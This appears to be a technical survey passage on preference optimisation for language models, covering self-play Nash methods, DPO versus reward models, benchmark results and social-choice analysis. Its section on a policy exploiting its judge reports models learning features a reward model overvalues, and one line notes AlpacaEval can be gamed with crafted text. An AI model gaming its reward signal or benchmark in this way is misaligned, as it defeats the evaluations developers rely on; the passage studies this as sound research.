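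In the last test, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible, but no more than a fixed limit in the last quarter of the episode. A policy that kept to that pace throughout could earn at most four times the limit. SPO's policy consistently exceeded this total by moving fast early and slowing down later. The policy saw only the current state, so it had to infer from that when to slow down.

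This result provides little evidence about the BTL assumption, because a single score for the whole trajectory determines every preference. The reward model did poorly because it scored each step separately and added up the results, so it could not directly represent a rule about the last quarter. Reward models for language usually process the whole response before scoring it, so they would not have this problem.

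### The cost of comparisons

Swamy and colleagues did not test a language model, and they assumed that comparisons were easy to obtain. In the true-reward test, SPO used about one million comparisons and the reward model used about 2.5 million, although Swamy and colleagues did not try to minimise either number. A simulator can easily supply this many. A million comparisons from human raters would be more than ten times the number Munos and colleagues used to train their preference model for summaries.

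Raters would also have to respond between updates. SPO can instead freeze the policy, collect a batch of pairs and send them for judgement together. The theory still holds if the batches grow more slowly than √T, but batching reduces only the delay, not the number of judgements. In practice, SPO for language therefore needs an automatic judge, and its policy will inherit that judge's mistakes.

Swamy reports two later projects that apply SPO to language models with such judges. One trains models to reason in languages with little training text. Its judge is given a reference answer in English, so it only has to pick the response that better translates it. This is meant to make the judge's preferences less cyclic. The other project uses a judge that compares responses on several criteria at once. The minimax theorem doesn't hold when payoffs are lists of numbers, so the proof for a single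 learner needed different mathematics. Both projects are separate from SPPO, a similarly named algorithm for language models from Wu, Sun and colleagues' *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024).

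## Later self-play methods for language models

Swamy and colleagues trained SPO policies with PPO and SAC. Wu and colleagues note that these algorithms take a lot of effort to keep stable on a large language model. Most later methods avoid such reinforcement learning algorithms. They sample responses from the current policy, have an automatic judge compare them, and fit the policy to the results with a loss about as simple as IPO's.

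### IPO on fresh samples

IPO learns from responses sampled from a fixed distribution μ. Online IPO, from Calandriello and colleagues, turns this into self-play by sampling both responses from the current policy and comparing them with a preference model. It uses the same loss, (ρ − 1/(2τ))².

When μ is the policy itself, IPO's closed-form solution becomes the fixed-point equation of the penalised game, so training can converge only to that game's equilibrium.

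Each update also matches self-play. Let h(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − p(y ≻ π)/τ. The step that replaced win rates with recorded choices also works here, so the loss equals the average of (h(y) − h(y'))² plus a constant. With the samples and win rates held fixed, its gradient is

2 E[(h(y) − h(y')) (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'))].

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them combine h for one response with the gradient for the other. They vanish because the responses are independent and ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The remaining two are equal, which leaves

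−(4/τ) E[∇log π(y) (p(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))].

Gradient descent on this loss therefore moves the policy in the same average direction as Nash-MD-PG with β = 0, where the opponent is the policy itself. Online IPO's gradient estimate can be less noisy because it learns from both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD-PG learns from only one.

IPO-MD draws both responses from the Nash-MD mixture of the current and reference policies. It converges to the same policy as Nash-MD-PG with the same β, but takes a different path because it trains on responses that the current policy did not produce.

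DPO's loss leads somewhere else. In the 55-55-95 example at τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the resting points are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Online DPO | 85% | 14% | 1% |

Offline DPO with evenly sampled pairs strongly favours B. Online DPO still fits BTL scores, but fresh samples are enough to make it favour A over B. Once C becomes rare, most informative comparisons are between A and B, so the scores follow the majority, which prefers A.

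Calandriello and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter policies to summarise news articles, using the same 3-billion-parameter preference model for every method except the reinforcement learning baseline. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2. Online DPO won 52.0% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG, roughly a tie. Nash-MD-PG aims for the equilibrium, as online IPO does, so that aim can't by itself explain online IPO's lead. Online IPO and online DPO performed very similarly when τ was small.

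### Fitting each round with a simple loss

Online IPO samples new responses for every gradient step. Other methods collect a large batch from the current policy, π_t, train the next policy on it, and repeat this for a few rounds. They start from the plain self-play update, which in logarithms is

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η p(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, treats this equation as a regression problem. For each prompt, the policy writes K responses and a preference model compares them with one another. If ŵ(y) is the average win rate of y against all K, the loss is

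L(π) = E[(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(ŵ(y) − 1/2))²], with y drawn from π_t.

A response's log-probability should rise by 0.2η if the response wins 70% of the time and stay the same if it wins half the time.

The SPPO loss replaces log Z with η/2, which is exact only if every response wins half the time. Otherwise log Z is larger, and the target probabilities add up to more than one. In the 55-55-95 example, with η = 10 and a uniform starting policy, the exact update gives A, B and C probabilities of 26%, 71% and 4%, while minimising the loss gives 32%, 62% and 6%, so the policy moves in the right direction but not as far. Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes the true log Z, although their experiments use the constant.

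This approximation lets SPPO set a target for each response separately, whereas DPO and IPO control only the gap between two responses. A successor, *S-SPPO* (2026), differs from SPPO mainly in its loss.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) compares two responses, so log Z cancels. Let

- g = [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))] / η
- z = σ(p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y' ≻ π_t)).

The loss is −z log σ(g) − (1 − z) log σ(−g). It is lowest when g equals the difference in win rates, which is the exact self-play update. The logistic function only converts g and the difference in win rates to probabilities, so the loss doesn't assume that raters follow the BTL formula.

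The practical version of DNO is much closer to DPO. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented it from the published description. For each prompt, the policy generates five responses and a stronger "teacher" model generates one more. A language model then grades all six from 0 to 6. Pairs with sufficiently different grades become training data for ordinary DPO, with π_t as the reference policy.

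Practical DNO thus puts responses back on a single scale. The judge reads all six together, so a response's grade may depend on the other candidates, but the preferences implied by one set of grades cannot form a cycle. DPO's loss also treats each recorded preference as certain, whereas z cannot exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Practical DNO trains only on pairs with large differences in grade, which is meant to reduce the error from this mismatch.

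INPO, the method of *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keeps the KL penalty. It applies online mirror descent to the penalised game, with this loss for each pair:

(log(π(y_w)/m_t(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/m_t(y_l)) − η/2)².

Here m_t is the same geometric mixture of π_t and the reference policy as in Nash-MD. The loss is the IPO loss with m_t as the reference policy and η in place of 1/τ. INPO samples both responses from π_t, and the mixture's normalising constant cancels in the difference of log-ratios. INPO therefore never has to sample from the mixture, which Nash-MD-PG can do only approximately.

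### Making the final policy converge

SPPO and the theoretical version of DNO follow the plain self-play update, so their guarantees apply to the average of all the policies from training. DNO also guarantees that each exact update produces a policy that beats or ties the previous one. But when preferences are cyclic, training can still cycle even if each policy beats the one before it.

A fixed KL penalty makes INPO's final policy converge, but only to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Researchers have tried several ways to get closer to the original game's equilibrium or to converge faster.

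*Optimistic* methods assume the opponent will keep moving as it just did. In the simplest version, the update uses twice the current win rates minus the previous ones. Near the equilibrium of the two-thirds cycle, with η = 4, plain self-play moves the policy about 7% further away at each step, while the optimistic version eventually moves it about 9.5% closer at each step.

ONPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, uses optimistic updates to improve the error of the average policy from 1/√T to 1/T after T rounds. For a closely related method with N options, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, prove that no rival beats the average policy more than

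1/2 + (2 log N + 1/2)/T

of the time. For three options and 10,000 rounds this gives 50.03%, compared with 52.1% from the SPO bound.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final policy can also converge under an optimistic update without a penalty. After an initial phase, the policy approaches the original game's equilibrium at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. The 55-55-95 example has no such equilibrium, and neither does any prompt with a response that loses to all the others.

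During training, COMAL and magnetic preference optimisation approximately solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, then repeat the process. In the 55-55-95 example with τ = 0.1, A's probability is 54%, 67%, 77% and 85% in the first four solutions, and it approaches 100% without any change in τ. However, the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the starting model, where the preference model's judgments are most reliable.

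*Extragradient* methods, including a variant called mirror-prox, take a trial step, measure the win rates there, and use them to take the real step from the original position. Each update needs two sets of comparisons, whereas an optimistic method reuses earlier results. Zhou, Fazel and Du used the extragradient approach in extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) in 2025. The proximal-point method of Tiapkin and colleagues is closely related.

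| Method | How it deals with cycles | What converges | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, theoretical DNO | Averaging | Average policy | Original game |
| INPO | Fixed KL penalty | Final policy | Penalised game |
| ONPO | Optimistic updates and averaging | Average policy | Original game |
| COMAL, magnetic preference optimisation | Moving reference policy | Final policy | Original game |
| EGPO | Trial steps with a KL penalty | Final policy | Penalised game; close to the original if the penalty is weak |
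| Proximal-point method | Approximate proximal steps | Final policy | Penalised game |

These rates have little relevance to current language-model training, which often lasts only a few rounds. Tsai and colleagues used three, but with 64 options, Hosseini and colleagues' bound guarantees that no rival has a win rate above 51% only after about 880 rounds.

A judge also can't compare responses that the policy never samples, so *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds deliberate exploration. Its method doesn't train a preference model, and it avoids a bound that depends exponentially on the KL penalty.

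### Uncertain preferences and more players

Nash learning treats the estimated preference function as exact, but a small error can create a false preference cycle. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) let the opponent also choose any preference function within a set distance of the estimate. The policy must then do well even under the worst of these functions.

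The first test used 60 small games, each with a cycle of two clear wins and one narrow win. Training that allowed for the right amount of error closed 91% to 97% of the gap between the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case score and the best possible worst-case score. But policies trained for large errors did worse than the ordinary Nash policy when the actual errors were small.

A larger test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to summarise Reddit posts with the small preference model PairRM. Three other language models judged the results. The robust method beat Nash-MD-PG in five of six comparisons, with win rates from 57.7% to 73.2%, and had a win rate of 49.2% in the sixth. It also replaced Nash-MD's mixture with a separately trained opponent, so the gain may not come entirely from allowing for errors.

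Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) extends the game from two players to many. *Towards General Preference Alignment* says this can represent richer preferences. The minimax theorem doesn't generally hold for more than two players, so the guarantee of winning at least half the time needs a separate proof.

### Results on AlpacaEval

Most of these methods were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model acts as judge and compares the evaluated model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent, by default GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for long answers.

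With PairRM as the judge during training, SPPO raised Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 to 28.5% and Llama 3 8B Instruct to 38.8%, a gain of more than 11 points for each. Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6% for INPO, which started from a Llama 3 8B model and used a larger open-weight preference model, and 44.7% for SimPO, an offline method that gives each response a single score. The figures can't be used to rank the methods because the starting models and data differ, but SimPO's result shows that a method can score high without treating training as a game.

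Tsai and colleagues ran their own experiments in 2024 with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, so their scores aren't comparable with those above. All figures in the next table are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o.

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, one round | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, two rounds | 41.6% | 13.6% |
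| DNO, three rounds | 45.3% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o also wrote the teacher's answers and graded every candidate in these runs. A judge tends to favour models that have learned from its answers, so part of the gain may come from closer resemblance to GPT-4o. The average length of Mistral's answers also grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, and no one has checked the length adjustment on answers like these. The benchmark is also easy to game, since a program that always returns the same specially crafted text can score 86.5% under the standard protocol.

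### Where the gains come from

A self-play method usually changes several things at once. It trains on fresh samples, often uses a stronger judge, repeats the process over several rounds and may drop the BTL assumption. Few experiments measure the effect of each change separately.

Tsai and colleagues removed parts of DNO one at a time in a separate set of Llama runs, where the full method scored 43.9%. Without the teacher's answers, the score fell to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO. Fresh samples and repeated rounds therefore gave no visible advantage on this measure without answers from a stronger model. The two runs used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison is loose. Before length adjustment, DNO without a teacher led offline DPO by 40.9% to 37.6%.

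Replaying some pairs from earlier rounds mattered even more, since leaving them out lowered the score by 9.9 points compared with a matched run. The number of responses per prompt mattered little, with scores between 43.9% and 46.0% for one to seven responses.

Three rounds gained 13.6 points when GPT-4o graded the candidates, but only 8.4 when Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o's grades may have been more accurate, or they may have matched the test better because GPT-4o also judged the final answers. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise.

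None of these runs tests the BTL assumption, because they all use DPO's loss and grades on a single scale. Calandriello and colleagues' comparison of online IPO with online DPO comes closer, since both methods used samples from the policy and the same preference model. IPO, whose loss does not assume BTL, did better, but the comparison covered only one task and small models.

SPPO's results are also weak evidence that cycles matter. SPPO used PairRM as its judge. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted BTL scores to PairRM's preferences between summaries, the predictions were off by only 3.1 percentage points on average, and just 1.4% of triples formed a cycle. If PairRM behaves similarly on SPPO's prompts, a method would have gained little by representing cycles.

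### Choosing an equilibrium at inference time

Hosseini and colleagues test the equilibrium without training the policy. In their *Best-of-Nash* method, a fixed model generates N responses to a prompt and a preference model compares every pair. A linear program then finds the equilibrium over those N responses, and the method samples its answer from that equilibrium. The usual alternative, *best-of-N*, picks the response with the highest reward score.

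For a controlled comparison, they trained a BTL reward model and a preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same human comparisons. Each then selected from 128 responses by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the selected answers with the responses that human raters had preferred in the HelpSteer2 dataset:

| Selection | Expected win rate |
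|---|---|
| Random response | 47.0% |
| Best-of-N with the BTL reward model | 64.0% |
| Best-of-Nash with the preference model | 68.0% |

These percentages are wins plus half the draws against the human-preferred responses, so they don't mean Best-of-Nash beat best-of-N 68% of the time. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a draw if its two verdicts differed. Hosseini and colleagues used 100 prompts per dataset in their main experiments, so each figure has a standard error of up to about 5 points, and a four-point lead could be chance.

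The lead may also come from the preference model rather than the equilibrium. In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used one preference model for both Best-of-Nash and a simpler rule that picks the response with the highest average win rate. Both chose from 64 responses:

| Dataset | Random response | Highest average win rate | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
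| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The simpler rule, picking the response with the highest average win rate, achieves most of the improvement. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses, that response also beat every other, so the equilibrium always chose it too. The two rules can differ only in the remaining sets, where the response with the highest average win rate may lose to another.

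Best-of-Nash also beat a fine-tuned policy, scoring 50.5% on HelpSteer2 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 41.5% for the same model after one epoch of Nash-MD-PG and 34.2% for the original model. But Best-of-Nash used 64 responses to each prompt and 2,016 pairwise judgments to compare them, while the Nash-MD-PG policy answered once. The policy's training also used β = 0.5, which did worse than 0.125 in Munos and colleagues' experiments.

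## What a separate reward or preference model contributes

Self-play needs a judge to evaluate each new batch of responses. The judge is usually a model trained on recorded comparisons, whereas IPO and GPO train the policy directly on those comparisons. The extra model may not help, since everything it learns about raters is already in the data.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that fitting a reward model can lose information about raters' preferences but can't add any. Sampling from the policy can't add any either. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same scores and training finds the exact optimum. Any advantage of a separate model must therefore come from the limits of real networks and training.

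### Judging responses nobody labelled

Calandriello and colleagues warn that an IPO or GPO loss can stay low while the policy moves towards bad responses outside the data. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls this the main weakness of offline preference training.

A separate model can score an unlabelled response as soon as the policy writes it. But neither the separate model nor the policy has been trained on a preference label for that response, so the separate model helps only if it generalises better than the policy's own scores.

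In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) started from six language models and trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons with the same loss. They used each policy's log-ratio, τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), as its score for a response y. The reward models were usually better at picking the preferred response, especially after paraphrasing or translation. On mathematics and code, which were not in the training data, the policies did as well or better.

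This is probably because a policy's score is a sum over the exact tokens in a response. Raising the score of one wording may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. A reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is often similar for two paraphrases.

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that judging is often easier to learn than writing. Razin and colleagues show that this explanation is incomplete, because a policy can learn to judge without learning to write. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The policy's log-ratios identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a reward model, but the policy never generated a correct route.

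This is possible because the scores measure changes in probability. At τ = 0.1, a lead of 1 in score multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so correct answers that began with a total probability of one in a billion would still reach only about 0.002%. The experiment therefore also shows a weakness of offline training, since a policy can order the recorded pairs almost perfectly and still write no good answers.

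### Averaging out noisy verdicts

A recorded verdict may be a mistake or a minority view. IPO limits how far one verdict can move the policy, and some GPO losses reduce the effect of errors, but neither identifies which verdicts are wrong. A reward model can estimate how often raters would agree with a verdict by averaging over similar pairs. SPO did not have this averaging when it used noisy verdicts directly.

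Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that a DPO policy memorised errors more easily than a reward model did. They trained both from the same 1.4-billion-parameter network on pairs of chatbot answers with randomly assigned winners. After three passes through the data, the policy had memorised the random winners almost perfectly, while the reward model was still close to guessing. More training might let the reward model memorise them too.

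They use this difference in a method called DP3O, which *distils* the reward model into the policy by training the policy on its predictions. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability p̂ of winning, the target is

t = α + (1 − α) p̂,

and the loss is −t log σ(τρ) − (1 − t) log σ(−τρ). Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 0 ignores the recorded verdict. With p̂ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.8, so the loss for that pair is lowest at τρ = 1.39. DPO's loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Distillation thus restores a limit that DPO loses when it drops the reward model, which Azar and colleagues had attributed to underfitting.

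In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and the verdicts followed the BTL formula exactly. The policy and the reward model used for distillation each had 2.8 billion parameters and learned from about 4,700 prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared DP3O with offline DPO and *iterative DPO*. In iterative DPO, the policy generates eight responses per prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. It ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts.

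The table shows win rates averaged over two opponents, the starting model and the preferred answers in the dataset:

| Verdicts reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

At 30% noise, both methods that use a reward model, iterative DPO and DP3O, beat offline DPO. At 45%, the reward model had learned very little, and iterative DPO did far worse than offline DPO. Iterative DPO uses the reward model to pick the best and worst of eight responses, which tends to select the responses with the largest scoring errors, and then treats each choice as certain. DP3O avoids the same drop in performance because it keeps the reward model's uncertainty.

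The reward model was also useful in a test where a language model supplied the true preferences, so the BTL assumption was no longer guaranteed to hold. The BTL reward model predicted those preferences with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for a smaller language model trained to compare two answers directly. The policy that DP3O trained with the reward model won 77.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while the one trained with the pairwise judge won 74.8%. A pairwise judge can represent cyclic preferences, but in this test that mattered less than how well each judge had learned the true preferences.

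### Feedback during training

A judge can also assess new responses as the policy changes. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues measured the effect of this on four datasets of summaries and chatbot answers. As in the GPO experiments, an 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the ground-truth verdicts. They trained one policy offline on recorded pairs labelled with these verdicts. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge the policy's new responses. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss.

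Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, with the clearest leads on summaries and helpfulness. The offline results came from a search over several settings. The online runs used only one, though earlier work had tuned it for summaries.

To test whether the online policy was simply trained on better data, Tang and colleagues saved its training pairs and the judge's verdicts, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. On three of the four datasets, this gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. The judge's extra verdicts therefore helped most when they concerned responses the policy was likely to write at the time. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't need to come from the very latest version of the policy.

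Better responses didn't help offline training either. It barely improved on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, and worked much better when at least one came from the starting model. IPO's solution reweights the reference policy, so an excellent response that the reference policy almost never generates can remain rare.

The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they did no better than chance at picking the preferred response in recorded pairs, where the offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time. Offline training had made the preferred responses less likely and the rejected ones even less likely, so much of the probability had moved to responses outside the data. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

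Zhang and colleagues separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the judge by running iterative DPO with two different judges:

| Training | Source of verdicts | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Recorded verdicts | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO | The policy's own log-ratios | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Separate reward model | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O | Probabilities from the reward model | 74.3% |

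Iterative training without a separate model scored 3.5 points higher than offline DPO, and replacing the policy's scores with a reward model's added another 5.9. DP3O closed half of this combined 9.4-point gap without fresh samples. The two studies are compatible, since a separate model can improve the labels on existing pairs and then help further by judging new ones.

The size of the reward model's contribution is less certain. According to the paper, all the runs used the same learning rate, but its appendix lists a rate ten times higher for the reward model than for the policies. Some of the reward model's advantage may therefore come from better training settings. The gains from distillation were also smaller on larger models. DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% with Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO.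 The DPO figures came from an earlier paper.

### What the judge costs

A reward model scores each response once, so n samples for a prompt need n scores. A preference model that reads two responses together needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to find the win rate of every sample against all the others. Running each comparison in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the response shown first, doubles that number.

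| Samples per prompt | Reward model scores | Pairwise comparisons | Comparisons in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

Each comparison also requires processing two responses, while a reward model scores one at a time. With 64 samples per prompt, a preference model that compares every pair has to process 63 times as many responses as a reward model, even if it compares each pair in only one order. With eight samples per prompt, Zhang and colleagues' 4,700 prompts require about 38,000 scores, but a pairwise judge would have to make about 132,000 comparisons.

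Online IPO and Nash-MD-PG can compare just one pair of responses per prompt at each step, though this gives a noisier estimate of each response's win rate. Even so, each of Tang and colleagues' online runs used 128,000 judgments, from 4,000 steps of 32 pairs. SPPO compares all the responses to a prompt with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

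The General Preference Model avoids most of this computation. It processes each response once, so n responses need only n passes through the large network, and comparing the resulting lists of numbers takes little compute.

IPO and GPO avoid all this overhead during training. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, offline DPO took 0.92 hours and iterative DPO took 2.67. DP3O, which uses distillation, took 1.55 hours, 42% less than iterative DPO. Distillation needs the reward model to score the recorded responses only once, whereas self-play must generate new text and run its judge throughout training.

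### When two-stage training does better

The equivalence between RLHF and DPO breaks down when either model is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method then does better, assuming that preferences follow the BTL formula and data are unlimited:

| | Reward model can express the true scores | Reward model cannot |
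|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the ideal solution | Equal | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

If the reward model is accurate, RLHF can use it to find the best policy that the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict the comparisons, which may be a different policy. Training DPO on fresh samples doesn't always correct this, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. If the reward model is the main limitation, DPO avoids its errors. When the reward model and the policy network are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform them.

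A policy is more likely than a reward model to fall short because its task is harder. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time, and each choice has to account for how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to generate them.

DPO can also need more data because of this. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task with d features, of which only k affect part of the reward. With n comparisons, the error in the learned scores is proportional to k log d / n for a suitable reward model and d / n for DPO. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, k log d is about 69, so the reward model's error is roughly 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

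That advantage depends on an estimator that limits the number of features it uses and is usually impractical to compute. The practical alternative has an error bound of √(k log d / n). The proof that DPO can't achieve an error below d / n requires n to be at least about d², and at that size the practical bound is larger than d / n. The theory therefore doesn't prove an advantage for a reward model that developers could easily train. Shi and colleagues' experiments provide some direct evidence of an advantage. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and a 774-million-parameter model, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO policies, especially when data were scarce.

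Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how badly DPO can fail with a limited policy, even when the BTL assumption holds and data are unlimited. In their example, A, B and C have true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and it produces the three responses in the proportions

exp(θ) : exp(−θ) : 1.

It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. It can't make A more likely without making B, the best response, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises A because A usually wins. The results at τ = 1 are:

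| Training | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, only A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true scores | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

The second row is the limit in which the other pairs disappear, but a large enough imbalance also makes A the most likely response when every pair is present. Under the BTL assumption, DPO is independent of μ only if the policy can adjust each response's probability freely. Dropping the BTL assumption doesn't help here, because IPO would also raise A's probability if it learned only from A against C, though by less.

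Wills and colleagues distinguish this problem, which a more flexible policy can solve, from the misfit that arises when no set of scores can represent the preferences.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which has no separate reward model but adds an adjustable number to the score of each recorded response. A penalty steers these numbers towards the part of the true scores that the policy can't represent, so the policy no longer has to distort its probabilities to fit that part. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. AuxDPO scored 39.3%, compared with 31.7% for IPO, 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% before training. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting the distortion.

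### When the policy exploits the judge

A separate reward or preference model helps only while it is accurate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as training moved the policy away from the responses the model had learned from. The policy's true win rate rose and then fell, even though training continued to reward the policy. The same happened in offline training, so removing the preference model didn't prevent over-optimisation.

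In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, online DPO did worse than offline DPO when both used an external reward model. The offline policy improved for about 200 steps and kept its gains. The online policy learned to exploit features that the reward model overvalued. Each update made those features more common in the next set of samples, and the reward model overvalued them again.

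This result is the opposite of Tang and colleagues' finding, and the noise experiment suggests why both can occur. Iterative DPO went from the best of the three methods to the worst as its reward model deteriorated. A policy trained offline also learns a judge's mistakes if the judge labels its data, but those mistakes are limited to a fixed set of responses, while a policy trained online can find new mistakes. A developer therefore needs to check the judge on the policy's latest samples, because high accuracy on the original comparisons doesn't show that the judge is still reliable.

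## Which method serves people who disagree

Even a perfectly accurate judge captures only how often raters prefer one response to another. When raters disagree, the method used to turn these pooled preferences into a single policy affects who benefits.

Suppose three groups of users value three responses on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
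| 2 | 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Each user prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), where u is that user's own utility. β sets how reliably users choose the response with higher utility, and is unrelated to the mixture weight in Nash-MD. At β = 5, a user picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

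Every user therefore fits the BTL formula exactly, but the pooled preferences do not. A beats B 53.6% of the time, A beats C 52.7% and C beats B 56.1%. Because A beats C, a single scale would require A to beat B at least as often as C does.

### The methods as voting rules

Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO put all their probability on the response with the highest fitted score. When pairs are drawn independently, this response is the Borda winner, so both methods act as the Borda voting rule. Nash learning acts as the maximal lottery rule, as *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) notes.

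The two rules can select different responses in the example above. If μ draws B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, the average win rates are 52.7% for A, 48.1% for B and 53.1% for C. RLHF and DPO then choose C. Nash learning chooses A, which beats both other responses and gives users more than twice the average utility. Under a uniform μ, all three methods choose A.

Swamy and colleagues instead compare reward-based methods to the Copeland rule, which counts wins. But their formula adds up the preference margins, which gives the Borda ranking when every opponent is equally common. The two rules agree in their illustration because every margin there is −1, 0 or 1, so adding margins amounts to counting wins and losses. The rules disagree in the 55-55-95 example, where A beats two responses and B beats only one, but B's margins add up to 0.8 and A's to 0.2. RLHF picks B because its total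 margin is larger, so Borda is the right comparison.

### Distortion

A user who slightly prefers one response and a user who strongly prefers it can cast the same vote. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose because of this. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average the method obtains, and the method's *distortion* is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the example above, the ratio is 0.21/0.09 = 2.33 for RLHF and 1 for Nash learning.

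Their central result is that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning attains this bound. The guarantee for RLHF and DPO is worse at every β, and their distortion is at least about β when β is large. Without a KL limit and with independently drawn pairs, the formulas give these values:

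| β | Best possible, attained by Nash learning | RLHF and DPO, at least | RLHF and DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

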